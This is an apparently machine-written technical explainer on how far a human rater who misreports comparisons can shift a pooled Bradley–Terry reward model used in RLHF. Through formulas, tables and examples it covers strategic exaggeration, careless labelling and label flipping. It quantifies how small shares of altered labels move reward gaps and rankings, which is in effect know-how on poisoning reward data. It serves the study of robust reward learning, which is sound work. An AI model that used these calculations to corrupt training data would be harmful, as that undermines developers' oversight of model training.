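# How far one misreporting rater can shift a pooled Bradley–Terry reward

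## Fitting one reward to comparisons from many raters

A reward model assigns a number, the reward, to each response an AI system might give to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of large language models (the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) fit a reward model to human judgments, then train the language model to produce responses with higher rewards. The judgments are comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual tool for turning comparisons into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Developers usually fit it to all raters' comparisons at once, so every rater influences the rewards, including any rater who labels dishonestly.

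### How developers collect comparisons

At an earlier stage, developers also train the language model to imitate good responses written by people. But good written responses are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) justifies the comparison step on the grounds that people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

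*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, in which the rater converses with the model and marks a preference between two possible replies. The eight-point scale runs from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, but developers usually discard the strength and keep only which reply won. Meta's Llama 2 used the strength as a margin when fitting the reward. Its successor, Llama 3, dropped the margin because the gains had shrunk.

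Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that some raters work through crowd platforms such as Mechanical Turk and others through data vendors such as Scale AI. According to Lambert, a small vendor contract costs around $500,000 and delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. Chat applications also ask ordinary users which of two answers, shown side by side, they like better. An AI model can also act as a rater. The arithmetic below is the same for labels from any of these sources.

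### The Bradley–Terry probability

Write r_A and r_B for the rewards of responses A and B. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a rater picks A over B to

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the two responses' chances of being preferred add up to 1.

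Running the formula backwards gives the reward a concrete meaning. The odds of A are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that it loses, and in this model they equal e^(r_A − r_B). Taking natural logarithms,

r_A − r_B = log( P / (1 − P) ).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of A, so the reward gap, the difference between two responses' rewards, is the log-odds that the first one wins.

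| Rate at which raters pick A | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Raising the share of labels that favor one option from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the reward gap, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 1.65. At 100% the log-odds are infinite. A few changed labels can therefore change the gap far more on a pair where raters nearly agree than on one where they split evenly.

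### The likelihood as a logistic regression

Fitting means choosing the rewards under which the observed choices were most probable. Number the comparisons from 1 to N, let g_i be the reward gap between the first and second response in comparison i, and let y_i be 1 if the rater picked the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood is

ℓ = Σ_i [ y_i log σ(g_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − σ(g_i)) ].

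Papers on RLHF often list the winner first, in which case every term becomes log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The two forms are identical.

Suppose raters compare one pair 100 times and choose A 60 times. The log-likelihood of a reward gap g is then ℓ = 60 log σ(g) + 40 log(1 − σ(g)), with slope 60 − 100σ(g). The slope is zero where σ(g) = 0.6, or g ≈ 0.41. At this maximum, the model predicts 60 wins for A, the same number the raters gave it. A similar balance equation holds for larger models.

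With many responses it is wasteful, and usually hopeless, to estimate each reward from scratch, because most responses turn up in only one or two comparisons. The remedy is to describe each response by a list of numbers φ, its features, and to make the reward a weighted sum of them, r = θ·φ, where θ holds the weights. The gap between A and B is then θ·(φ_A − φ_B). Calling the feature difference x,

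P(A over B) = σ(θ·x).

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The predictor is x, the outcome is the rater's choice, and there is no intercept. For example, suppose the features are length in hundreds of words and whether the response cites a source. If A has 300 words and a citation, and B has 100 words and no citation, x is (2, 1). Weights of 0.2 and 0.5 then give a reward gap of 0.9, so A should win about 71% of the time.

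Having a separate reward for every response is a special case in which each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. Then x has a 1 in A's place, a −1 in B's and zeros elsewhere, and θ is the list of rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces linear features to Springall in 1973 and the logistic-regression form to Bockenholt in 1988.

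In a modern reward model, the features φ are a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Developers add a layer of weights that turns these features into one score. They generally train the language model too, so φ changes during fitting. The logistic-regression description is exact when φ is fixed and approximate when the whole network is trained.

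Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every difference, and therefore every probability and the likelihood, unchanged. Analysts fix this constant by convention, for instance by setting one response's reward to zero. With linear features, θ is likewise undetermined along any direction in which no compared pair differs. If the two responses in every pair have the same length, the data cannot determine the weight on length. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so a model with a separate free reward for each response leaves differences between responses to different prompts undetermined. Estimating those differences requires features shared across prompts. Any claim about how far a rater has moved "the reward" must therefore be about reward differences, or about weights that the comparisons determine.

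### Pooling the raters

The usual Bradley–Terry fit ignores which rater made each comparison. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), which studies reward learning for simulated robots, gives each rater a trust coefficient that multiplies the reward gap. Its log-likelihood sums over raters and then over each rater's comparisons. If a rater's coefficient is near zero, their comparisons have little effect on the fit, and if it is negative, their labels are reversed. Setting every coefficient to 1 recovers the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

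That ordinary fit does not depend on who made each comparison. Its result, the pooled estimate, is the single reward that maximizes the likelihood of all raters' comparisons taken together. Each comparison counts once, so a rater's weight is the number of comparisons they supplied. A rater who labels 500 of 10,000 pairs has a share of α = 0.05 and the same weight as five raters combined who label 100 pairs each.

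Rater identities are often removed before a reward is fitted. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's public HelpSteer2 dataset provides aggregated scores without rater identities, and that datasets which keep each rater's labels are scarce. Removing identities would be harmless if raters were interchangeable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of rater effects among the Bradley–Terry assumptions, but adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

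When raters differ, pooling amounts to a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", which affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of the users are well off and would rather read something else. If 80% of the comparisons come from such users and each group votes as a bloc, the pooled reward gap is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, against the grant information. This gap arises even though no user lies, and it is the same whether the poorer users mildly like the information or badly need it. Conitzer and colleagues reasonably describe fitting a reward model to diverse sources as aggregating preferences implicitly and opaquely.

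A rater's weight depends on how labels for the same pair are combined. When several raters label a pair, developers often keep only the majority label. With three raters, one rater's label then matters only when the other two disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority voting as standard, but also tests using each rater's label as a separate training instance. The share α directly measures a rater's influence only when labels are used separately or each pair has a single rater.

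The other practice is to weight rankings so that each prompt counts equally. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. If every pair had the same weight, a nine-way ranking would count six times as much as a four-way one. OpenAI corrected for this by dividing by the number of pairs, as Lambert explains. A rater's share in such a fit is their share of the total weight, which the raw count of pairs would overstate or understate.

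### Why a rater might misreport

A misreport is a set of labels that differ from those the rater would truthfully give on the same pairs. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formal definition, in which the pairs stay fixed, a truthful rater draws labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of their own reward, and a misreporting rater draws them from those of some other reward.

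The obvious motive for misreporting is to steer the model. A rater who would truthfully pick A 60% of the time, but expects everyone else to favor B, can pull the pooled reward gap further toward A by picking A every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this incentive from voting theory, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes do better by misreporting than by telling the truth. Misreporting strategically takes some knowledge of how developers combine the labels, a condition that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) includes in its warning about strategic raters. The proofs do not establish how often paid raters have that knowledge or care enough to use it.

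Saving effort is probably a more common motive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as one who flips a coin on some comparisons and judges the rest properly. If a careful reading would favor A 95% of the time and the rater reads only half the pairs, A wins 72.5% of that rater's labels, and the implied reward gap falls from 2.94 to 0.97. This kind of carelessness pulls reward gaps toward zero without favoring any particular response. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that unpaid users have even less reason to take care.

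A rater can also hand the work to a chatbot. Cox (September 2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI's models for this reason. Labels produced this way would lean consistently toward the chatbot's preferences rather than vary at random.

Some evidence on how such behavior is distributed across people comes from research surveys, not preference rating. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions and found AI help in about 1% of them, with 5% of workers accounting for 64% of the assisted ones. If preference raters behave similarly, most bad labels come from a few people, and their effect depends on what share of all the labels those people supply.

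Some raters depart from their own judgment because someone tells them to. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the possibility that an outside attacker compromises some of the many raters a large project needs. The instruction may also come legitimately from the developer. Vendors and developers agree on long labeling guidelines, and Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow them or their own values. When raters are hired to apply guidelines, it makes sense to call them truthful if they apply the guidelines honestly and to treat following their private taste as the deviation.

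Sometimes a rater may have no truthful label to depart from. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without a real opinion, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The truthful labels are best read as a benchmark, meaning the labels this rater would have given without the motive in question. The pooled estimate depends only on the labels, so the same calculation applies whether the rater is sabotaging the reward, bored or following instructions.

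Suppose one rater supplies a fraction α of all comparisons and misreports on them, while everyone else's labels stay the same. How far does the pooled estimate move from where it would have been had that rater been truthful, and how does that distance depend on α? The distance may not be proportional to α on pairs where the other raters nearly agree, because the log-odds scale is uneven. On those pairs, a rater with 2% of the comparisons might not shift the estimate exactly twice as far as a rater with 1%.

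## What counts as one rater's effect

A rater's effect on the pooled estimate is the difference between two fits, so it depends on the choice of second fit. An analyst could remove the rater's comparisons, add extra comparisons, or keep every pair and change only the labels, which is the only one of the three that measures a misreport. The resulting effects can differ in size and even in sign.

### Removing, adding and relabeling

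Suppose ten raters each judge the same pair 100 times. Nine of them pick A over B 40% of the time. The tenth would truthfully pick A 70% of the time but reports A every time.

| Comparisons in the pool | Wins for A | Rate | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine raters only | 360 of 900 | 40% | −0.41 |
| All ten, the tenth truthful | 430 of 1,000 | 43% | −0.28 |
| All ten, the tenth always reporting A | 460 of 1,000 | 46% | −0.16 |
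| All ten truthful, plus 100 extra labels for A | 530 of 1,100 | 48.2% | −0.07 |

The misreport raises the pooled rate from 43% to 46%, which shifts the reward gap by 0.12. Removing the rater would lower the rate from 46% to 40% and shift the gap by 0.25, about twice as much. Roughly half of that 0.25 comes from the rater's honest preference for A, which would have been in the pool anyway. Adding 100 labels for A to the truthful pool also shifts the gap more than the misreport does, by 0.21, because it adds 100 wins, while the misreport converts only 30 losses.

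The two measures can also have opposite signs. If the tenth rater flips a coin on every comparison, A wins 410 of 1,000 and the gap is −0.36. Removing this rater would lower the gap by 0.04, which suggests that the rater pulled the pool toward A. But the gap is 0.08 lower than it would be with the rater's truthful labels, so the coin-flipping moved the pool toward B.

A developer deciding whether to discard a suspect rater needs to know the effect of removing that rater, and can compute it. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) defines the effect of a group of training examples as the change from refitting without them, and one of its applications is dividing credit among crowdworkers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares fits with and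 without a person to measure how their participation affects everyone else's welfare. It treats this separately from the effect of giving one source slightly more weight. The effect of a misreport is harder to measure than the effect of removal, because nobody observes the labels the rater would truthfully have given.

Voting theory makes a similar distinction. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) distinguishes bribery, which changes the preferences that some voters report, from control, which changes the structure of the election, for instance by adding or deleting voters. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) treats adding votes and deleting votes as separate problems.

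With more than two responses, removing a rater can also change which pairs the dataset compares. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the fitted reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time and over equally many comparisons. Every response wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same reward. Now suppose every rater is honest and one of them supplied all the comparisons between C and A, which favored C. Without that rater, the fit puts A above B by 0.41 and B above C by 0.41, and so A above C by 0.81.

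Holding the pairs fixed avoids this, but it leaves out one way raters can influence the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* observes that contributors can shape the result through the comparisons they provide as well as through their labels. A rater who writes the prompts, or converses with the model before choosing between two replies, partly controls the pairs.

### A changed policy or flipped labels

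"Changing the labels" could mean that the rater adopts a different labeling policy, such as always picking A when an honest rater would pick it 70% of the time. It could also mean that the rater draws honest labels first and then flips some of them.

The definition from Kleine Buening and colleagues given earlier is of the first kind. They chose it because allowing flips after the draw would make it hard to distinguish strategic manipulation from noise correction. For example, a rater whose honest rate is 70% might happen to produce 66 labels for A in 100 comparisons. Flipping four more to A would make the dataset reflect the rater's preferences more accurately, yet a definition based on flips would count it as tampering. Work on robustness to corrupted data often uses the second kind, in which an adversary alters a given fraction of the samples.

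The choice of definition affects how to read the ten-rater example, where the 30 changed labels are an expected value. In any one dataset, the misreport changes a label each time an honest rater would have picked B, which happens 30 times, give or take about 5. The shift is 0.14 if honest labeling would have produced 66 wins for A, and 0.11 if it would have produced 74. The formulas are the same under both definitions. With the rater's underlying rates, they give the shift for a typical large dataset, and with the realized counts, they give the exact shift for one dataset.

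### The balance equation

The fit to 100 comparisons of one pair, worked through earlier, matched the observed number of wins. The general version follows from differentiating the log-likelihood. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the slope of log(1 − σ(z)) is −σ(z). Comparison i, with feature difference x_i and label y_i, therefore contributes (y_i − σ(θ·x_i)) x_i to the derivative with respect to the weights θ. At the maximum these contributions sum to zero, so

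Σ_i σ(θ·x_i) x_i = Σ_i y_i x_i.

This is the balance equation. The right-hand side is the observed total for each feature, and the left-hand side is the total that the fitted probabilities imply. For example, if one feature is length and the winning responses in a dataset are 3,000 words longer in total than the losing ones, the fitted probabilities must also imply an expected excess of 3,000 words.

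When every response has its own reward, the equation sets each response's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth call this the retrodictive criterion in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). They trace its appeal to a remark about sports leagues, that it would be strange to conclude from the results alone that a team should have won more games than it did.

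The labels affect the fit only through these totals. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could reverse all three labels without changing any response's number of wins. The pooled estimate would stay exactly where it was. What counts is the net change in the totals, which for a rater who replaces labels y_i with y_i′ is

Σ (y_i′ − y_i) x_i, summed over that rater's comparisons.

Dividing the change in the totals by the number of comparisons in the pool gives the rater's share α times the average change per comparison the rater labeled. Relabeling therefore moves the observed totals in exact proportion to the number of labels changed, provided the changes fall on the same mix of pairs. A rater with 10% of the comparisons moves the totals twice as far as one with 5% who misreports in the same way, and this proportionality is just as exact at 50% or 90%. Wojtowicz and colleagues reach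 an equivalent result for raters who label the same mix of pairs. They find that the totals used in the pooled fit are the average of the totals implied by each rater's reported preferences, weighted by each rater's share.

The left-hand side is a function that depends on the pairs and the weights but not on the labels. A misreport therefore changes only the target on the right, whereas removing or adding comparisons changes both the function and the target. This is the mathematical reason for defining the shift by relabeling.

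Any departure from proportionality must then arise in the last step, when the fit turns totals into rewards. As long as a finite estimate exists, each set of totals gives exactly one set of reward gaps among the responses the comparisons connect, but the relation is nonlinear. If the other nine raters pick A 880 times out of 900, the tenth rater's same 30 changed labels raise A's wins from 950 to 980. The pooled rate rises by three percentage points, as before, but the reward gap goes from 2.94 to 3.89, a shift of 0.95 instead of 0.12.

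Proportional totals also explain why raters benefit from exaggerating. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, a person's welfare is a linear function of the totals, so a rater always gains by reporting a stronger version of their true preferences. However strong the report, a stronger one would benefit them more. The tenth rater takes this to its limit by always choosing the favored response.

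Exact proportionality and the logistic-regression form both require fixed features. If developers train the whole language model, the gradient of the reward gap replaces x_i and changes during training, so the observed totals depend on the fitted parameters as well as the labels.

### Borda counts

The balance equation links the Bradley–Terry model to the Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each response by the average rate at which raters prefer it to the other candidates. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when pairs are drawn uniformly and each response's reward is a free parameter, the fitted rewards are in the same order as the Borda counts.

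*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that if every response meets every other equally often, a response with a higher win rate gets a higher reward. A response with reward r has an expected win rate equal to the average of σ(r − r_z) over all responses z, counting a meeting with itself as half a win. This average is the same increasing function of r for every response, and by the balance equation it must equal the observed win rate. The paper traces the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo, who published the model in 1928, before Bradley and Terry.

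A pooled Bradley–Terry reward can go against the majority's preference. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore gets the highest reward, although three of the five people prefer blue to red.

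One of those three could report green over red, against their real opinion, which would cut red's wins to 6 and tie it with blue. In the Bradley–Terry fit, changing that one label out of 15 reduces the gap between red and blue from 0.31 to zero, even though no label on the red–blue pair has changed. If a second member of the group did the same, blue would lead by 0.27. A misreport on one pair can thus shift the gap on another, which the two-response example cannot show.

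The Borda result requires balanced comparisons, with each pair of responses compared equally often. In the cycle described earlier, all three responses tie when the pairs are balanced, and the ranking that appears after a rater is removed comes entirely from the missing pairs. The balance equation holds whether or not the comparisons are balanced. The Borda result also requires fitting each label separately. Halpern and colleagues note that when developers keep only the majority label for each pair, the fit instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win.

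### Shifted gaps and changed rankings

Borda counts determine the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. A misreport can change either. In the ten-rater example, the gap moves from −0.28 to −0.16 and B stays ahead. The tenth rater already reports A every time, so they cannot shift the gap any further. If the other raters report A 40% of the time, a rater who always reports A must supply more than a sixth of all comparisons to put A ahead. In the color example, a single label removed red's lead.

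Voting theory is mostly concerned with who wins. In the Borda control problems, for instance, the task is to determine whether adding or deleting a limited number of votes can make a chosen candidate win outright. The winner is also what matters when a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses. In that case, a shift of 0.12 has no effect unless the two leading responses were already within 0.12 of each other.

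The result of training a language model against the reward also depends on the size of the gap. Halpern and colleagues give the standard idealized result, in which training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose A and B are the only two responses and were equally likely before training. With β = 10, A ends up with a probability of about 6% if the gap is −0.28 and about 17% if it is −0.16. The misreport nearly triples how often the model gives response A, even though the reward model still ranks B higher.

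## The exact shift for two responses

When raters compare only responses A and B, the fit has one unknown, the reward gap between them, and the balance equation gives it directly. Let the pool hold N comparisons, with αN of them from the rater in question. The other raters pick A at rate p. This rater would truthfully pick A at rate t and in fact reports it at rate q. A's pooled rate is then (1−α)p + αt with truthful labels and (1−α)p + αq with the misreport. The fitted probability must equal the pooled rate, so the fitted gap is the log-odds of that rate. With logit(m) as shorthand for log(m/(1−m)),

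shift = logit((1−α)p + αq) − logit((1−α)p + αt).

For the ten raters in the earlier example, p = 0.4, t = 0.7, q = 1 and α = 0.1. The formula gives logit(0.46) − logit(0.43) = 0.12, which agrees with the count of wins.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) also average the win probability over raters. They note that a reward which fits this average must have a gap equal to the average's log-odds. No reward can fit it exactly when preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier three-response example, or when a model's features are identical for two responses, which forces their gap to zero. Neither problem can occur with only two responses whose features differ, so the formula is exact.

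It helps to write the same shift in counts. Let W and L be A's wins and losses in the truthful pool, and let k be the number of labels that the misreport turns from B to A. Then

shift = log((W + k)/W) + log(L/(L − k)).

One term measures how much the misreport adds to A's wins, and the other how much it takes from A's losses. In the ten-rater pool, with 430 wins and 570 losses, 30 changed labels contribute 0.07 through the wins and 0.05 through the losses. In the variant that starts with 950 wins and 50 losses, the same 30 labels contribute 0.03 through the wins and 0.92 through the losses. The second contribution is large because the changed labels remove more than half of A's losses.

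### A rater who always reports A

The formula becomes much simpler for a rater who shares the general view of the pair, so that t = p, but reports A every time, so that q = 1. The truthful pool then has odds of p/(1−p) for A. Under the misreport the odds are ((1−α)p + α) / ((1−α)(1−p)). Dividing the second by the first leaves 1 + α/((1−α)p), and since the share ratio ω is α/(1−α),

shift = log(1 + ω/p).

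The quantity ω/p is the number of comparisons this rater supplied for each win A received from the other raters. If the others gave A 45 wins in 900 comparisons and this rater adds 100 more wins, A's odds rise from 45/855 to 145/855, a factor of 145/45, or 1 + 100/45. A's losses among the other raters cancel out of this factor. A truthful rater with t = p would have left the odds unchanged, so removing this rater has the same effect here as correcting the misreport. This is not true in general.

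When ω is far below p, log(1 + ω/p) is close to ω/p and ω is close to α, so the shift is about α/p. In this linear approximation, doubling a rater's share doubles the rater's effect.

| Share α | Share ratio ω | p = 0.05, exact | linear | p = 0.5, exact | linear | p = 0.95, exact | linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
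| 10% | 0.111 | 1.17 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.79 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.04 | 10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

On an evenly split pair the linear figure is still within 10% of the exact one for a rater who supplied half of all the comparisons. Expanding the logarithm in powers of α shows why:

log(1 + ω/p) = α/p + α²(2p − 1)/(2p²) + terms in α³ and higher.

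The α² term is zero at p = 0.5, negative below it and positive above it. So the shift grows more slowly than the rater's share of the comparisons on pairs where the others prefer B, and faster on pairs where they prefer A. A rater with 50% of the comparisons has about 17 times the effect of a rater with 1% at p = 0.05, and 68 times the effect at p = 0.95.

The columns also start at different levels. A rater with 1% of the comparisons moves the gap about 17 times as far by contradicting a near-consensus for B as by exaggerating a near-consensus for A. By symmetry, a rater who always reports B shifts the gap by −log(1 + ω/(1−p)), so when 95% of the other raters prefer A, the shifts are those in the p = 0.05 column with a minus sign.

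Once ω is well above p, nearly all of A's wins come from the misreporting rater, and the shift is roughly log(ω/p). With p = 0.01, shares of 5%, 10% and 20% produce shifts of 1.83, 2.49 and 3.26, so each doubling of the share adds about 0.7, roughly log 2. This pattern also requires α to be modest. Near α = 1, the share ratio rises from 9 at a share of 90% to 99 at a share of 99%, and the shift again climbs steeply.

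These results assume both t = p and q = 1. A rater who truthfully prefers A more than the others do has less room to exaggerate. With p = 0.5 and a 10% share, always reporting A shifts the gap by 0.20 if the rater's truthful rate is 50%, by 0.12 if it is 70% and by 0.04 if it is 90%. A rater who would truthfully pick A every time cannot push the gap further toward A. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that as raters' honest choices approach certainty, the pooled fit approaches a strategyproof voting rule. In that limit, a rater can change which response to favor but cannot exaggerate how strongly they favor it.

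### Where the order reverses

Each additional percentage point of share raises A's pooled rate by the same amount, 1 − p of a percentage point. What varies is how much the log-odds respond. If m is the pooled rate, the slope of logit(m) is 1/(m(1−m)), so the marginal effect of the rater's share is

(1 − p) / (m(1 − m)).

The denominator is largest at m = 0.5. If the other raters prefer B, the marginal effect therefore falls as the rater's share grows, until the pooled rate reaches one half, and then rises. At p = 0.05, the first percentage point of share shifts the gap by about 0.2. A point adds 0.04 when the pool is evenly divided and 0.11 when the rater supplies 90% of the comparisons. If the other raters are evenly split or prefer A, the marginal effect rises from the beginning because the pooled rate starts at or above one half.

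The pooled rate reaches one half when (1−α)p + α = 0.5, or

α = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p).

This is also the point at which A overtakes B. An extra comparison therefore moves the gap least where it can change which response ranks first. The threshold share is 2% when the others pick A 49% of the time, 9% at 45%, 17% at 40%, 33% at 25% and 47% at 5%. The number of comparisons the rater must supply equals A's deficit among the other raters. In the ten-rater example the deficit is 180, which gives the threshold of one sixth stated earlier.

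For a rater who reports A at some rate q below 1, the threshold rises to (0.5 − p)/(q − p). A rater with q at or below one half cannot put A ahead. The rater's truthful rate t does not affect this threshold, but it does affect whether the misreport changes the order. In the ten-rater example, with p = 0.4 and t = 0.7, honest labels would also put A ahead once the rater's share passed (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.7 − 0.4), or one third. Lying therefore changes the order only when the share is between one sixth and one third.

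Below the threshold, the gap can change a lot without changing the order. A rater with 20% of the comparisons at p = 0.05 moves it from −2.94 to −1.15, and B still leads. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar effect in reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, with the chosen and rejected responses randomly swapped at rates from 0% to 50%. The average reward margin fell faster than the accuracy of the predicted winners. The margin halved with about 16% of labels swapped for a small model, DeBERTa-v3-base, and with about 33% swapped for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

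These results can be compared with the two-response formula. Swapping a random fraction s of all labels affects a pair the same way as a rater with share s whose reports reverse the common view, so q = 1 − p. The order then holds until s reaches 50%. The gap halves at s = 24% if the original rate is 70%, at 19% if it is 90% and at 8% if it is 99%, and the required s never exceeds 25%. DeBERTa's 16% is within this range, but Gemma's 33% is outside it. The likely reason is that the formula assumes the model reproduces each pair's log-odds, which a network sharing its weights across many pairs does not do. The experiment supports the general pattern, that margins can shrink well before rankings change, more than the exact numbers.

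### Adding comparisons and replacing them

The curve's shape depends on whether the shift is plotted against the share ratio ω or against α. As a function of ω, the shift log(1 + ω/p) has slope 1/(p + ω), which falls as ω grows. The curve is therefore concave for every p, so each further comparison from the rater has less effect than the one before. As a function of α, the shift is concave until the order of the two responses reverses and convex afterward.

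The two axes describe different ways for a rater's share to grow. Raising ω means the rater labels more comparisons while everyone else's labels stay as they are. A's losses are fixed and its wins grow one at a time, so each new win is a smaller proportional increase. Raising α in a pool of fixed size means the rater's labels replace other people's, which both adds wins and removes losses. When few losses remain, removing one makes a large proportional difference, and this eventually outweighs the diminishing returns on wins.

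If p = 0.5 and one rater contributes 500 wins for A to a pool of 1,000 comparisons, the other raters supply 250 wins and 250 losses, and the shift is log 3, or 1.10. If the developer reassigns 250 of the others' comparisons to this rater, A has 875 wins and 125 losses, and the shift is 1.95. If the rater instead adds 250 comparisons to the original 1,000, A has 1,000 wins and 250 losses, and the shift is only 1.39. A project that pays for a fixed number of labels is in the first situation whenever one prolific rater labels comparisons that would otherwise have gone to others. A chat application that collects votes from anyone is usually in the second.

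### The limit on the pooled gap

The pooled rate is a weighted average of p and q, so it lies between them. Because the log-odds rise with the rate, the pooled gap lies between logit(p), the gap implied by the other raters' labels, and logit(q), the gap implied by the misreporting rater's labels. A rater who reports A 90% of the time cannot raise the pooled gap above 2.20, even by supplying 99% of the comparisons.

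The shift itself can never exceed logit(q) − logit(t), the change in the gap implied by the rater's own labels. For a rater who moves toward A, the pooled win rate is (1−α)p + αq with the misreport and (1−α)p + αt without it. Both rates include the same contribution from the other raters, and adding the same positive amount to the top and bottom of a fraction pulls it toward 1, so the ratio of the pooled win rates is smaller than q/t. The same argument applies to the loss rates, and combining the two gives the limit. If a rater's truthful rate is 70% and the reported rate is 90%, the pooled gap cannot move by more than 2.20 − 0.85, or 1.35. With a 10% share and p = 0.4, it moves by 0.08.

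Always reporting A removes the ceiling, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. The shift is still finite if the misreporting rater's share of the comparisons is below 100% and the other raters chose each response at least once. Otherwise the fit may have no finite estimate. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives a general test for this problem. The ceiling also applies only to a single gap. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with several features and other ways of combining raters, one strategic rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

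The pooled gap generally differs from the average of the raters' gaps. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that when raters differ, the pooled fit fails to converge to their average utility even with unlimited data. Averaging the gaps would make each rater's effect exactly proportional to their share. Suppose the others pick A 5% of the time and a rater with a 10% share reports A 95% of the time. That rater shifts the average gap by 0.59 and the pooled gap by 1.13. If the others are evenly split, the same rater shifts the average by 0.29 and the pooled gap by only 0.18. Pooling thus gives extra weight to a dissenter from a near-consensus. With averaging, however, a rater who always reported A would have an infinite gap and would dominate the result however small their share. To avoid estimating each rater's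 gap from choices alone, Echenique and colleagues use response times, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. A rater could presumably exaggerate under that method too, by answering quickly.

### Comparison with sampling error

If the honest raters labeled the pair a second time, the gap would be slightly different. The standard error is the usual measure of this variation. *Location-adjusted Wald statistics for scalar parameters* (2017) gives Nm(1−m) as the statistical information about the log-odds in N yes-or-no outcomes with rate m. The standard error is one over the square root of this, or 2/√N on an evenly split pair.

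A rater who supplies n of the N comparisons and always reports A shifts the estimated reward gap of an evenly split pair by about 2n/N. The shift equals one standard error when n = √N. With 25 comparisons, that is 5 labels, or 20% of the pool, and both the shift and the standard error are about 0.4. With 10,000 comparisons it is 100 labels (1%), and with a million it is 1,000 (0.1%). The share needed shrinks as the dataset grows because adding comparisons reduces the standard error but not the shift caused by a fixed share of misreports.

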